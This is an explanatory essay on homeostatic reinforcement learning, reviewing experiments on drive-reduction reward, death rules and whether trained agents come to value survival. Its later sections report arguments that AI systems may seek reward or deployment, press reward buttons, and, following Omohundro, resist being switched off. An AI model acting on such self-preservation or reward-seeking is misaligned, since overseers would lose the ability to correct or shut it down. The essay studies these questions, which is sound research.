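A designer may want an agent to do something besides survive. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic, Franz and colleagues, 2026) weights each reward by the probability that the agent has survived up to that point. The paper proves that adding a constant to every reward then has the same effect as adding that constant times the agent's survival probability to its objective. Doubling the constant therefore doubles the weight on survival. The survival probability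 here is an average over future steps, with the nearest steps counting most.

Milosevic and colleagues used this approach to train a simulated human body with 90 muscles to walk. The reward at each step was 1 minus the effort, so the constant 1 rewarded the agent for continuing. In their model, "survival" means staying within limits on quantities such as joint torque, and exceeding a limit lowers the probability of continuing without ending the simulation itself. The gait that most resembled human walking appeared after 21 million steps, compared with 90 million for an existing method that did equally well.

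### When drive measures the risk of dying

In Yoshida's grid world, the reward is also a drive cost. If the drive is (E − 60)²/1000, which is a squared drive with a setpoint of 60, then minus the drive is exactly log p, except when the agent eats poison. More generally, one can read a drive as a measure of mortality risk if:

D = −log p

With this drive, drive-reduction reward in an endless life ranks policies in the same order as the drive cost, which here is the discounted sum of Yoshida's rewards. Staying near the setpoint then means keeping the average log of the survival probability high. Yoshida remarks that other rewards might have the same best policy but allow faster learning, and drive-reduction reward would be one candidate.

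Hulme, Morville and Gutkin (2019), in *Neurocomputational theories of homeostatic control*, review this family of theories and suggest that survival constraints could avoid some of its problems. According to Yoshida and colleagues, they also argued that the properties of the drive function are compatible with the survival curves that ecologists study. This makes it plausible that animals' drives evolved to track danger. But a drive can have the right general shape without equalling −log p, and the two can differ in several ways.

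One is the drive's scale, which an animal's choices can't reveal because multiplying the drive by 10 doesn't change which policy is best. But if the drive measures risk, the same multiplication turns a survival probability of 0.9 into 0.35. With the example animal's plain drive, being one unit short of energy would mean a 63% chance of dying on the next step, even though the animal is perfectly safe there.

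Another problem is how needs combine. If hunger and thirst are independent dangers, their survival probabilities multiply, so their drives should add, but Euclidean distance doesn't add them. Suppose a hungry animal has a drive of 0.3 and a thirsty one has a drive of 0.4, which correspond to survival probabilities of 0.74 and 0.67. An animal that is both hungry and thirsty should then have a survival probability of 0.50. Euclidean distance gives it a drive of 0.5, which corresponds to 0.61. That would be correct only if being hungry made thirst less deadly. The exponents that Keramati and Gutkin prefer have the same problem, so it is hard to read their drive as the combined risk from independent needs.

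Dangers unrelated to the internal state cause a problem only if the agent can influence them. A constant background risk, like that of the well-fed flies, adds the same amount to the drive at every step, which cancels out in drive-reduction reward. But the agent can choose to avoid a cliff, and a drive that depends only on energy can't represent that risk.

Keramati and Gutkin describe their drive as the negative log of the probability of finding the animal in a given state, not of the probability that it survives there. They borrow this idea from the free-energy theory of the brain, which holds that organisms act to avoid surprising states. Rare states are often dangerous, but not always. A drive that measured rarity would be too high for a state that is rare because animals recover from it quickly, and too low for a dangerous level of hunger, which may be common in a hard winter.

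### What staying alive is worth to an animal

Yoshida's model partly follows the ethologists Richard Sibly and David McFarland, who treated behavior as an optimal control problem with an objective that depends on fitness. Fitness depends on reproduction as well as survival, so behavioral ecologists usually value an animal's survival by how much it can still be expected to reproduce.

John McNamara and Alasdair Houston developed models of this kind, in which the best action depends on the animal's state, such as its fat reserves. Each state has a reproductive value, which in a simple case is the number of offspring the animal can still expect if it behaves as well as possible. Death has a value of zero. The value of an action is then:

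offspring produced now + chance of surviving × reproductive value of the next state

Suppose a thin bird can expect one more chick and a fat bird can expect three. Feeding in the open will make the thin bird fat but carries a 20% risk that a hawk will catch it. Feeding under cover is safe but leaves it thin. The thin bird can expect 0.8 × 3, or 2.4, chicks if it feeds in the open and 1 if it feeds under cover, so it should take the risk. Once it is fat, it should stay under cover, because it can expect 3 chicks there and only 2.4 in the open. An agent that only maximized its chance of surviving the day would stay under cover in both cases.

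In models that maximize the probability of staying alive, a fat bird has more to lose by dying than a thin one, whereas under drive-reduction reward the thin bird often has more to lose. If evolution shaped animals to maximize their chance of survival, a well-fed animal should be careful to avoid being killed, and drive-reduction reward alone doesn't explain why it would be.

Reproductive value also explains why a parent might die for its young. If a bird can save three chicks only by dying, and could expect just one more chick if it escaped, it leaves more offspring by staying. If it could expect five more, it would leave more by escaping. In these terms, survival is worth as much as the reproduction it makes possible, and an animal that will never reproduce again or help its relatives gains nothing from surviving.

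Keramati and Gutkin acknowledge such sacrifices and still expect homeostasis to explain much of what animals do. But they limit their theory to rewards that correspond to a regulated internal variable, and leave social rewards as a challenge for later work. A parent whose drive depended only on its own energy and temperature would have no reason to defend its chicks.

The theory can be extended so that one animal's condition affects another's behavior. In one version of the experiment in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, each agent observes its partner's internal state as well as its own. Observing a partner's hunger doesn't by itself give an agent a reason to relieve it, since the agent's reward may still depend only on its own internal state. But if a parent's drive also rose with its chicks' hunger, the parent could earn more reward by feeding them than by feeding itself.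 It might starve as a result, although nothing in its reward would refer to reproduction.

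## What have experiments with homeostatic agents shown about survival?

Simulated agents with drive-reduction reward can learn to survive for a long time even when dying carries no penalty. In most of these experiments, however, an agent dies only if it lets an internal variable drift far from its setpoint, which the reward already discourages. In one study, an episode could also end while the agent itself was comfortable, and agents rewarded only for their own condition didn't learn to prevent this.

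### Which homeostatic reward works best

*Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis* (Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues, 2021) compared several earlier methods of turning an internal state into a reward, using agents that controlled their own bodies through continuous movements. Rewards based on the difference in drive performed best. *深層恒常性強化学習と内受容感覚に基づく方策選択機構* (Yoshida, Kanazawa and Kuniyoshi, 2023) reached the same conclusion. It also found that agents learned more easily with a network that explicitly switched between behaviors according to the body's internal state.

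Drive-reduction reward and the drive cost favor the same policies when an agent's life never ends. So if drive reduction does better than the drive cost in an experiment, the difference must come from how agents learn or how their lives end.

Drive reduction may make learning easier because it gives an agent the whole benefit of a meal at once. A penalty on drive at each step spreads the benefit over all the later steps on which the agent is less hungry. The penalty also creates a problem if episodes can end in death, because an agent that dies avoids all later penalties. Longer lifetimes alone wouldn't be enough to tell which of these differences mattered more.

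The drive cost can still produce sensible behavior. The foraging agents in *Planning and hierarchical behaviors in homeostatic optimal control* (2025) minimized a combination of homeostatic error and movement costs, and they planned ahead when resources were sparse.

### Simulated animals that walk to their food

An agent that has to reach food must learn to move. In a 2025 review, Yoshida and colleagues describe 2024 simulations in which whole-body movement emerged as a side effect of regulating internal states, without any reward for walking itself. They also cite a robot study from 2024 as evidence that the method works outside simulation. Even with real hardware, researchers have to decide what counts as death, because a robot with a flat battery isn't dead in the sense used here if someone can recharge it.

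In the 2024 nutrition study by Yoshida and colleagues, a simulated four-legged animal with eight joints chooses how to move them 20 times per second. It lives in a walled field with ten red and ten blue food balls, and it eats a ball by moving its body close to it. Each ball adds 0.1 to the nutrient of its color, while both nutrients normally fall by 0.00015 per step. The animal dies if either nutrient leaves the range from −1 to 1. Otherwise, the episode ends after 60,000 steps, or 50 minutes of simulated time.

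An animal that started at the setpoint and never ate would die after about 6,700 steps. The reward was 100 times the reduction in squared drive, minus small penalties for posture and effort. Training took up to 150 million steps, or about 87 days of simulated time, so the animals could learn over many lives.

Yoshida and colleagues then stopped the learning and tested the animals for 8,000 steps on food with different mixtures of nutrients. In the most unbalanced tests, each ball of food contained 0.02 of one nutrient and 0.08 of the other. An animal that started at the setpoint would run out of the scarce nutrient if it ate 10 balls or fewer, and would die from an excess of the plentiful one if it ate 28 or more. The survivors' average diets resembled three patterns that biologists have found in locusts, depending on how the simulated body processed nutrients. The averages leave out the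 animals that died, so they don't measure how likely an animal was to survive.

The animals also showed a habit in the tests that could be dangerous. In training, an animal short of blue nutrient could correct this by eating blue balls. In the tests, balls of both colors contained the same mixture, but animals short of blue nutrient kept collecting blue balls even when the mixture was mostly red nutrient and they already had too much red.

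Another experiment by the same researchers varied how much each nutrient counted in the drive, which changed the drive at death but not the fatal limits. At the most extreme setting, blue counted 16 times as much as red. An animal that ran out of red while its blue level was ideal would die with a drive of 0.12, compared with 1.88 if it ran out of blue instead. If the drive is frozen at death, dying from a lack of red is no worse than living forever with a blue deficit of 0.25.

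As the weight on blue increased, the animals let their red level stray further from its setpoint. In some of the food tests, so few of the 20 animals survived that Yoshida and colleagues left out the results. These deaths are only weak evidence that a lower drive at death makes agents less careful, because the unfamiliar food could have killed the animals no matter how well they had learned to avoid running out of red.

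### A worked case: finding food that moves

A simpler experiment lets us calculate the value of death. Yoshida (2025), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning in Homeostatic Regulation*, trained agents with a single energy level, whose setpoint is 0. At each step, an agent can rest or pull one of three slot machine arms. One arm gives food with a probability of 0.9, and the others give nothing. The food has a 1% chance of moving at each step.

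Energy falls by 0.05 per step, and food adds 0.12. The drive is the square of the energy level. The reward is 100 times the reduction in drive, minus a small penalty for any action except resting. If energy leaves the range from −1 to 1, the agent dies and the program resets both the agent and its environment. A life lasts at most 2,000 steps.

An agent that starts at the setpoint and never eats dies after about 20 steps. An agent that chose an arm at random on every step would also die, because it would gain an average of 0.036 energy per step and lose 0.05. To live long, an agent has to find the arm with food and notice when the food moves.

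Yoshida gave all the agents a network with memory but varied what they could observe. Agents that observed only their energy level did not survive long, except when the food happened to stay at one arm. They could detect that they had eaten but had no direct record of which arm they had chosen. Agents that also observed their previous action soon learned to reach the 2,000-step limit, and did even better if they observed their last four energy levels instead of only the current one.

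Both groups had the same homeostatic reward and death rule. The difference in lifespan came from what the agents could learn about the food, so a short life doesn't show that an agent had no incentive to survive.

### Why these agents survive without a penalty

In Yoshida's experiment, the drive is below 1 whenever the agent is alive and at least 1 when it dies. If the program records the drive at death and then stops the reward, the agent is in the same position as the example animal at its limits. It always does better by staying alive, apart from the penalty for its actions.

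Those action penalties slightly favor death because they stop when the agent dies, but they are unlikely to matter near the limits. With γ at 0.99, even a penalty of 0.01 on every step adds up to only 1, while recovering from the edge of starvation is worth almost 100.

The table compares recovery with starvation for an agent with an energy of −0.95, which will die on the next step if it doesn't eat. It assumes that γ is 0.99, that the agent can find food whenever it needs to, and that a new life starts at the setpoint. It leaves out action costs and multiplies the drive cost by 100 to match the scale of the drive-reduction reward.

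| Reward | Return from recovering | Return from starving |
|---|---|---|
| Drive reduction, using the drive at death | +87 | −10 |
| Drive reduction, using the drive after the reset | +87 | +90 |
| Drive cost, stopping at death | −365 | −100 |

Under the drive penalty, the agent scores better by starving than by recovering. The fatal step carries a penalty of 100, while recovering means being penalized for more than ten further steps of hunger.

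The second row applies if the program resets the agent before calculating the last reward. The drive then appears to fall from 0.90 to 0, as if the agent had eaten a meal that met its needs exactly. Yoshida doesn't specify when the program calculated this reward or whether the learning algorithm treated the reset as the end of a life.

The agents' long lives can't settle these questions. Even if the reset were rewarded like a meal that restored the agent to its setpoint, an agent already there would have to go through about 20 steps of growing hunger to reach the reset, so regular eating would still give a higher return. The agent would do better by starving only if its energy had fallen below roughly −0.8, and a well-trained agent rarely gets that hungry. If the program used the drive at death, it would hardly matter whether the algorithm treated the reset as the end of an episode, because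 a new life that starts at the setpoint has a value close to zero.

These agents can learn to survive because their drive becomes high before they die. They receive a penalty for each step towards starvation and a reward for each meal that moves them away from it, and they can learn from both without associating anything with death itself.

As with the example animal and the cliff, a long life in this environment doesn't show that the agent would avoid a death that leaves its drive unchanged. Suppose Yoshida added an arm that killed the agent without changing its energy. An agent at −0.5 would lose a return of about 24 by choosing this arm. An agent at its setpoint would get a return of 0 from dying and about −0.1 from living on, if food were always easy to find.

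The difference of 0.1 is too small to expect a trained agent to rush to the fatal arm. But a comfortable agent would have no reason to avoid the arm either, so its behavior might depend on incidental details of its training. For example, it might avoid the arm when comfortable only because it had learned to do so when hungry.

### When a partner's death ends the episode

*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* comes closest to testing a death at low drive. In its simplest experiment, one agent has access to food and can eat it or pass it to a partner, who can only wait. Each agent's energy is either high or low. High energy becomes low with a probability of 0.1 per step, and food makes it high again. The episode ends if either agent has low energy for ten steps in a row.

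If the partner starves, the feeder's interaction with its environment ends too. This counts as death for the feeder in the sense used here, even if its own energy is high. The feeder's drive is 0.05 when its energy is high and 3.0 when it is low. It can keep its energy high indefinitely by eating at every step.

Once the feeder's energy is high, eating constantly brings no further reward, because its drive doesn't change. The end of the episode brings no reward either, so the feeder loses nothing when its partner starves. Passing food leaves the feeder with a 10% chance of becoming hungry. If it eats on the next step and γ is 0.99, passing food lowers its discounted reward by about 0.003 on average, before any scaling of the reward.

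The agents behaved as this calculation predicts. When the reward depended only on the feeder's own energy, the feeder rarely passed food, and episodes didn't get longer with training. Letting the feeder observe its partner's energy made little difference. Episodes became long only when Yoshida and Man added half of the partner's drive to the feeder's own. A feeder with this coupled drive passed food often, and one that could also observe its partner's energy learned to pass food when the partner needed it.

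The same pattern appeared in a row of five positions, with food at one end and the partner at the other. Energy fell by 0.003 per step, and the episode ended if either agent's energy left the range from −1 to 1, so an unfed partner that started at 0 would starve after about 333 steps. In one version, the feeder had to infer its partner's energy from simulated emotional expressions. Without coupling, episodes lasted between 295 and 368 steps on average, about as long as expected if the feeder never helped. With coupling and training in reading the expressions, they lasted between 2,147 and 2,812 steps on average.

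Coupled feeders learned to carry food in the same environment, so the difficulty of carrying it doesn't explain why uncoupled feeders failed. But coupling also rewards the feeder for each delivery, which is much easier to learn from than a distant ending. An uncoupled feeder might therefore have failed to help even if the ending had penalized it. Testing feeders that were penalized when the partner starved, but not rewarded for feeding it, would have shown whether they could learn from the ending alone.

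Helping requires only modest sacrifices in these experiments. In the row of five positions, a delivery and the walk back take ten steps and use 0.03 of the feeder's energy. The feeder also gives away food worth 0.1, enough to sustain the partner for about 33 steps. To maximize immediate reward alone, a coupled feeder with food in reach of both agents should feed its partner first if the partner's energy deficit is about twice its own.

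In a third environment, both agents can move around a field. At each step, each agent has a 1 in 2,000 chance of an accident that lowers its energy to −0.7. That agent then can't move until its partner feeds it, and it dies after about 300 steps without help. Coupled agents learned to rescue each other, while uncoupled agents didn't. But no agent could give its life to save its partner, because the death of either one ended the episode for both.

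### Agents that cannot die

Some homeostatic simulations don't include death. In one by Laurencon and colleagues, a continuous-time agent moves through a two-dimensional world with several resources and two kinds of fatigue. Muscle fatigue stops the agent from running and eventually from walking, while extreme sleepiness forces it to sleep. The agent learned where to find what it needed, and its estimate of future drive was lower near the resource it lacked.

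Laurencon and colleagues say their agent learned to act in a way that benefits survival. But their learning algorithm has no step for death or restarting, so even an agent that learned nothing would have survived. The experiment shows that the agent learned to regulate its internal state, which would help it survive in a world where neglecting that state was fatal.

Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, studied agents that can't die but whose episodes can end early. In one task, the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. It also has three needs that grow over time, which it can relieve by seeing new views, picking up objects and opening doors. It receives drive-reduction reward for relieving these needs and a separate reward for completing the task. The episode ends when the agent reaches the goal or after 640 steps, and the learning algorithm treats reaching the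 time limit as a true end to the episode.

Some of Metoyer's agents could also set all their needs to zero by pressing a button. Metoyer calculated which plans would give the highest return in 200 layouts of the task. When needs grew quickly, the best plan that used the button always included two presses, one at the start and one just before the goal. The second press makes sense because the final drive counts heavily in the return of a life that ends.

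Metoyer trained the agents with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm also used in the nutrition study and Yoshida's 2025 experiments. The task was solved in 71 of 80 training runs without the button but only 2 of 80 with it. Most of the agents trained with the button acted almost at random while keeping their needs low. They earned a return of about 0.7, although plans that solved the task would have earned at least 1.46 in every layout. When Metoyer penalized the agents 0.1 for each press in one setting, all 20 runs succeeded.

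These results suggest that a trained agent's behavior can't be reliably predicted from its optimal policy alone. Metoyer's agents missed a plan with twice the return of what they did. A homeostatic agent could likewise fail to discover that dying at its setpoint gives a higher return, or fail to avoid a death that greatly lowers its return.

### The death rules compared

The table summarizes how episodes end in these experiments and what that means for the agent's drive.

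| Experiment | What ends an episode | Agent's drive at a death | How long agents lived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshida and colleagues, two nutrients | A nutrient outside −1 to 1, or 60,000 steps | At least 1 with equal weights, as low as 0.12 with unequal weights | Some survived 8,000-step tests; in some tests with unequal weights, few did |
| Yoshida, moving food | Energy outside −1 to 1, or 2,000 steps | At least 1 | Up to the limit if they observed their last action |
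| Yoshida and Man, passing food | Either agent low on energy for ten steps, or 2,000 steps | Can be at its minimum if the partner starves | Long only with coupling |
| Yoshida and Man, row of five positions | Either agent's energy outside −1 to 1 | Can be near zero if the partner starves without coupling | About 300 to 370 steps without coupling, over 2,100 with coupling and training |
| Yoshida and Man, open field | Either agent's energy below −1 | Can be near zero if the partner starves without coupling | Long only with coupling |
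| Laurencon and colleagues, several resources | No death | None | No deaths possible |
| Metoyer, key and door | Reaching the goal, or 640 steps | None | No deaths possible |

As of 2026, no published experiment appears to have changed only the death rule while keeping the reward the same, or to have given an agent with drive-reduction reward a hazard that could kill it without affecting its internal state. The poison in Yoshida's 2016 grid world comes close to such a hazard, but the agent's reward was based on its chance of survival instead of drive reduction.

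## Can a trained agent come to value survival for its own sake?

A homeostatic agent that lives a long time could be pursuing comfort, food or survival itself, or just following habits that happen to keep it alive. The return formula defines the best possible policy, but training produces a network that earned enough reward in the situations it met. An agent with any of several different goals could have earned that reward.

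### How value spreads back from a meal

Temporal-difference learning is a common way to estimate the value of a state. After each step, the algorithm calculates a new estimate for the state the agent has just left by adding the reward the agent received to γ times the estimated value of the next state. The difference between the new estimate and the old one is the prediction error, and the algorithm moves the old estimate part of the way towards the new one. In Keramati and Gutkin's model, a learner of this general kind uses drive reduction as its reward.

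Suppose the example animal repeats its walk to a meal two steps away, with rewards of −1, −1 and +30. All estimates start at zero, γ is 0.9, and each update fully replaces the old estimate with the new value. The table excludes everything after the meal.

| Estimated value after | Two steps away | One step away | At the food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trip 1 | −1 | −1 | 30 |
| Trip 2 | −1.9 | 26 | 30 |
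| Trip 3 | 22.4 | 26 | 30 |

On the first trip, only the feeder gains value. On the second, the place next to it becomes worth −1 + 0.9 × 30, or 26, and on the third, the starting point becomes worth −1 + 0.9 × 26, or 22.4. The animal now stores a value for each place but not how it got that value. If someone empties the feeder, the starting point will keep its value of 22.4 through two wasted trips and lose value only on the third.

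An agent can learn to protect its life in the same way. Suppose a designer trains the agent near a cliff with a penalty of 100 for dying, then later removes the penalty. The places near the edge still have low stored values, so the agent avoids them and never gets the experience that would correct those values. It still treats falling as bad even though falling is no longer penalized.

Drive-reduction reward complicates this a little, because it doesn't give a full battery a high learned value. An accurate value estimate is higher when the agent is low on charge and has a charger within reach than when it is at its setpoint. The agent can still acquire a strong habit of recharging, because the reward comes from the increase in charge.

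A planning agent stores what its actions lead to and works out their value when it chooses. If it learns that a feeder is empty, walking to it loses its value at once. The agent would also stop avoiding a cliff once it learned that falling no longer led to anything it counted as bad. For such an agent, the value of survival still depends on what survival leads to.

### Telling a habit from a plan

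Psychologists distinguish habits from plans with a test called outcome devaluation. The experimenter trains an animal to do something for a reward, makes the reward unattractive in a different setting, and then lets the animal perform the action again. The action brings no reward during this last stage, so the animal can't use it to discover that the reward has become unattractive. An animal that plans should lose interest in the action immediately.

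In a 1982 experiment, Adams trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets and then paired the pellets with illness. Rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed less afterwards. Rats that had earned 500 pressed as much as rats whose pellets had not been paired with illness. With enough practice, the pressing no longer depended on the pellets' value.

This doesn't mean that the rats had come to value pressing for its own sake. If they had, we would expect them to look for another way to press when the lever jammed. An agent that avoids only the cliff it trained beside may likewise just have a habit. Survival would describe its goal much better if it also recognized unfamiliar dangers and found new ways to escape them.

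Long practice doesn't always produce habits. Kosaki and Dickinson found in 2010 that rats trained with a choice between two actions, each for a different food, still responded when a food lost its value, even after extensive training. In artificial agents, the designer's choice of algorithm matters more than the amount of practice. An agent without a means of planning can't use planning even when it has had little practice.

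A change in the animal's needs can also change what food is worth. According to the drive formula, a meal should lose its appeal as soon as an animal is full, but rats trained to press for food while hungry go on pressing when they are less hungry, unless they have already eaten that food in the less hungry state. Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues replicated this finding in *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*. *Incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment* describes a similar result with thirst. Rats learned, while hungry, to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. When they were later thirsty instead, they behaved as if they didn't know that sugar water was especially satisfying, unless they had already drunk it while thirsty.

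Rats that had disliked salty water went eagerly to its source the first time they were short of salt. In *Hedonic Loops and Taming RL*, Millidge finds this puzzling if the brain relies on stored values, since those should take time to relearn. One reader replied that the rats probably imagined how the salt would feel, which is a form of planning. Millidge thinks they could have done it without planning, by storing a separate value for each kind of reward and changing how much each value counted as their needs changed. So an immediate change in behavior doesn't prove that an animal plans.

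Learned responses can work against the need that produced them. Keramati and Gutkin discuss an experiment in which animals received a daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature, after a distinctive signal. Over eight days, the animals learned to counteract the drop. On the ninth day the signal came without the alcohol, and the learned response pushed their temperature above its setpoint. The response took several more days without alcohol to weaken.

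### Does a trained agent want reward?

An agent that wanted only reward would value survival only as far as survival increased its return. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that training usually doesn't produce agents like this. Suppose you go for pizza with friends and enjoy the first bite. The reward strengthens the thoughts that led you there, such as "the pizza shop is nearby", so you come to seek out pizza and friends. It strengthens thoughts about reward only if you were having them.

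Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer only if it reliably prefers reward without the completed task to the completed task without reward. A homeostatic agent need not meet this definition. Its reward strengthens whatever in its network led it to food, perhaps a tendency to approach red balls when its red nutrient is low. It can learn this tendency without representing its drive, its reward or its death.

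Turner argues that selecting the agents that earn the most reward doesn't necessarily select agents that want reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal is the only red object in a room, training favors agents that reach red objects as much as agents that reach the goal. Similarly, evolution selected for genetic fitness but produced animals that don't try to maximize it.

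A better objection is that whether an agent pursues reward depends on its algorithm. *When is reward ever the optimization target* records the writer gwern's view that reward is the target of a broad range of reinforcement learning methods. An agent that predicts the reward from each plan and picks the plan with the highest prediction is straightforwardly pursuing reward. Turner later added that his essay addresses methods without such planning. PPO is one of these methods, so his argument applies to Yoshida's and Metoyer's agents.

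Theorems also guarantee that some algorithms will find the best policy, whatever the agent represents during training. Turner objects that the theorems' conditions fail in the real world, where an AI that tried every action at least once would quickly kill itself. This objection is convincing for a robot with one body, but less so for a simulated animal that can die thousands of times in training, particularly in a world as small as Yoshida's slot machines, where the agent has only four actions to try.

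Turner also accepts that an agent that happens to press a reward button early in training will become more likely to press it again. Something like this may have happened to the agents that Metoyer gave a reset button.

If Turner is right about agents trained with PPO, the calculation that a comfortable agent does better by dying shows which behavior training would reinforce if the agents experienced such deaths often enough, not what they will do. Until then, they could learn to pursue anything that correlated with reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* similarly argues that anyone who thinks AI systems might come to seek reward should also take seriously related goals that training favors, such as being deployed. Staying alive is an obvious candidate for such a goal in a homeostatic agent, which has to be alive to eat.

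### When two goals coincide throughout training

An agent shows goal misgeneralization when it stays competent in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the one its designer rewarded. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2021) reports an experiment in which a means took the place of an end. The agent moved through a maze containing keys and chests. It received reward only for opening chests, and each chest it opened used up a key.

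In training, there were twice as many chests as keys, so the agent did well by collecting every key it could find. The researchers then tested it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. It went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless and the delay lowered its discounted return. Sometimes it even tried to collect the pictures of keys that showed how many it already had.

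Survival could have the same role as the keys. In most homeostatic experiments, an agent dies only when its drive is high, so reducing drive and staying alive require much the same behavior. Training therefore does little to determine which of the two goals the agent learns.

The goal a trained agent learns probably depends on which is easier to learn. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to favor goals that involve simple features and allow frequent progress. Survival meets both criteria poorly, because the agent is alive in everything it observes and has nothing to compare this with. Its energy level and its distance from food, by contrast, change constantly. A small agent therefore seems more likely to learn "keep energy away from the limits" or "go to red balls when red is low" than anything as general as survival. This fits the behavior of Yoshida and colleagues' simulated animals,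 which kept collecting blue balls that no longer met their need.

A trained agent may also not have a single goal. In another game, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a coin that was always beside a wall at the right-hand end of the level. The part of the network that estimated value gave its highest estimates near the wall. When the researchers made the wall passable, the part that chose actions moved the agent straight through it in all 114 cases. Similarly, a homeostatic agent's value estimates could suggest that survival is a goal while its behavior does not, or the reverse.

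A few situations that separate the goals can be enough to correct the agent. In the coin game, placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels helped greatly. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, found that the share of such levels needed varies. They trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that was usually in one corner of a maze. With standard training, the mouse kept heading for the corner unless about 10% or more of the levels had the cheese elsewhere. When the cheese was usually on a dish, placing it off the dish in 1% of levels was enough to stop the mouse from simply heading for the dish.

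They also proved that training on a few levels where the goals conflict may not help. Suppose returns run from 0 to 1 and the goals conflict in 1% of training levels. An agent that follows the wrong goal everywhere loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best return may leave the wrong goal in place.

For survival, low stakes could have the same effect as rarity. In Yoshida's experiment with moving food, for example, an agent at its setpoint would gain almost nothing by dying painlessly. Even if chances to die painlessly were common in training, an agent that always refused them would still earn nearly the highest possible return.

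Abdel Sadek and colleagues reduced misgeneralization by training more on the levels where the agent fell furthest short of the best return. With drive-reduction reward and no death penalty, this method would push a comfortable agent towards dying, so a designer who wanted the agent to survive would do better not to correct its mistaken goal.

Goals can also outlast the training that produced them. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to find an object of a particular color and shape in a maze, then retrained most of them to find a different object. They tested 108 agents on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 mazes for each pair. The agents' choices were fairly consistent, since a single score for each object correctly predicted which of two objects an agent would reach more often for about 90% of the pairs held back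 for checking. The retrained agents still favored features of their first object, even when the new object didn't share them.

An agent first trained with a survival bonus might therefore keep protecting its life after a designer switched it to drive reduction alone. But this would be an old goal persisting, since Brown and Young rewarded both objects directly. The keys are better evidence that a means can become a goal, because the agent never received a reward for collecting them.

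An agent that values a means even slightly for its own sake could neglect the end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* analyzes a world where an agent must pass through an unpleasant state to reach a large reward, then wait a long time before it can try again. If the agent's reward function gives the unpleasant state even a small positive reward, its best policy can be to stay there forever. The paper concerns reward functions that people write or that programs learn from human choices, but survival has a similar structure. An agent gets relief from hunger only occasionally, whereas it can be alive at every step. If it came to value being alive at each step a little, the total could outweigh a great deal of hunger.

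### A test that would separate the goals

To find out what a homeostatic agent has learned to value, an experimenter would have to offer it choices in which different possible goals lead to different decisions. One test could offer a painless exit, which ends the agent's life without changing its drive. Another could offer a long deprived life or a short comfortable one, each ending in a painless death. The long life might hold the example animal's energy at 20 for 1,000 steps, and the short one at 50 for 10 steps. Both lives could supply energy through a drip so that meals don't affect the comparison.

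| What the agent has learned to pursue | Painless exit at an energy of 50 | Painless exit at 20, with food in reach | Long deprived or short comfortable life |
|---|---|---|---|
| The highest drive-reduction return | Takes it | Eats first | Short |
| Staying alive | Refuses | Refuses | Long |
| As much time in comfort as possible | Refuses | Refuses | Short |
| Eating | Refuses | Refuses | No preference |
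| Nothing beyond its habits | Depends on similar situations in training | Depends on similar situations in training | Depends on similar situations in training |

The first row follows from comparing the animal's current drive with its average future drive. In the choice of lives, the short life's return is higher by 30, whether the animal starts at an energy of 20 or 50. If the agent refused the exit at 50, that would be evidence against the first row, but it wouldn't show that the agent valued survival, because an agent that wanted comfort or food would also refuse.

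It is hard to teach the agent what the exit does without also training it to take or refuse it. If the agent learned by taking the exit at its setpoint, the reward would start to favor taking it again. The experimenter could instead make the exit available in training only when the agent was hungry and had food nearby, when every goal in the table gives it a reason to refuse, and first offer the exit at the setpoint after learning had stopped. Even then, a refusal might be a habit from training.

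For the choice of lives, the experimenter could use doors whose color signals a long or short life and whose shape signals comfort or deprivation. Training would offer only long comfortable lives against short deprived ones, so that an agent pursuing survival and one pursuing comfort would choose the same door. The test would then offer a long deprived life against a short comfortable one. For half the agents, shape should signal length and color should signal comfort, because Brown and Young found that shape tends to influence their agents' choices more than color does. Without this swap, an agent that noticed shapes more easily would appear to care more about comfort.

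Yoshida, Metoyer, and Laurencon and colleagues didn't offer their agents either choice. The closest result comes from Yoshida and Man's feeders, which were often comfortable when their partner's hunger ended the episode. An agent that had learned to value its own survival, and understood the danger, should have fed the partner. But the feeders may never have connected the partner's hunger with the end of the episode, so this isn't strong evidence about what they valued.

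An agent needs some kind of internal model to understand the danger. Horibe and Yoshida (2024), in *Emergence of Implicit World Models from Mortal Agents*, suggest that homeostatic agents could develop one without a designer building it in. They regard avoiding death as the most fundamental goal of life. They propose giving a homeostatic agent a network with memory and training it across changing environments. Earlier work found that networks trained in a similar way can behave as if they plan, even though the training algorithm doesn't plan. Horibe and Yoshida expect mortal agents trained this way to acquire implicit models of their world, along with motives such as curiosity.

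This is a hypothesis, and the paper reports no experiment. It could be tested with outcome devaluation, by changing what a food does to the agent's energy, letting the agent learn this away from its usual surroundings, and checking whether it stops going to the old feeder. Even an agent that passed this test might have a poor model of death, since it has no observations from after it dies.

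## Is survival a terminal value, an instrumental value or neither?

Anyone can read an agent's reward function, although training leaves it uncertain what the agent will pursue. People could still disagree about survival's place in that function. Survival might be only a means of collecting reward. It might instead be the same thing as a well-regulated body, so that an agent rewarded for one is rewarded for the other. Or the agent might care about its condition only on the assumption that it is alive, in which case survival would be neither a means nor an end. If a designer adds a score for staying alive, survival seems to become an end in itself.

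### Staying alive to collect reward

The case for the instrumental answer applies to goals in general. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves unless something explicitly counteracts this. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, gives the example of a robot whose goal is to play chess. If someone switches it off, it plays no more games, so being off is very bad by the robot's own standards. (Omohundro's "drives" are unrelated to the drive D in the homeostatic formula.)

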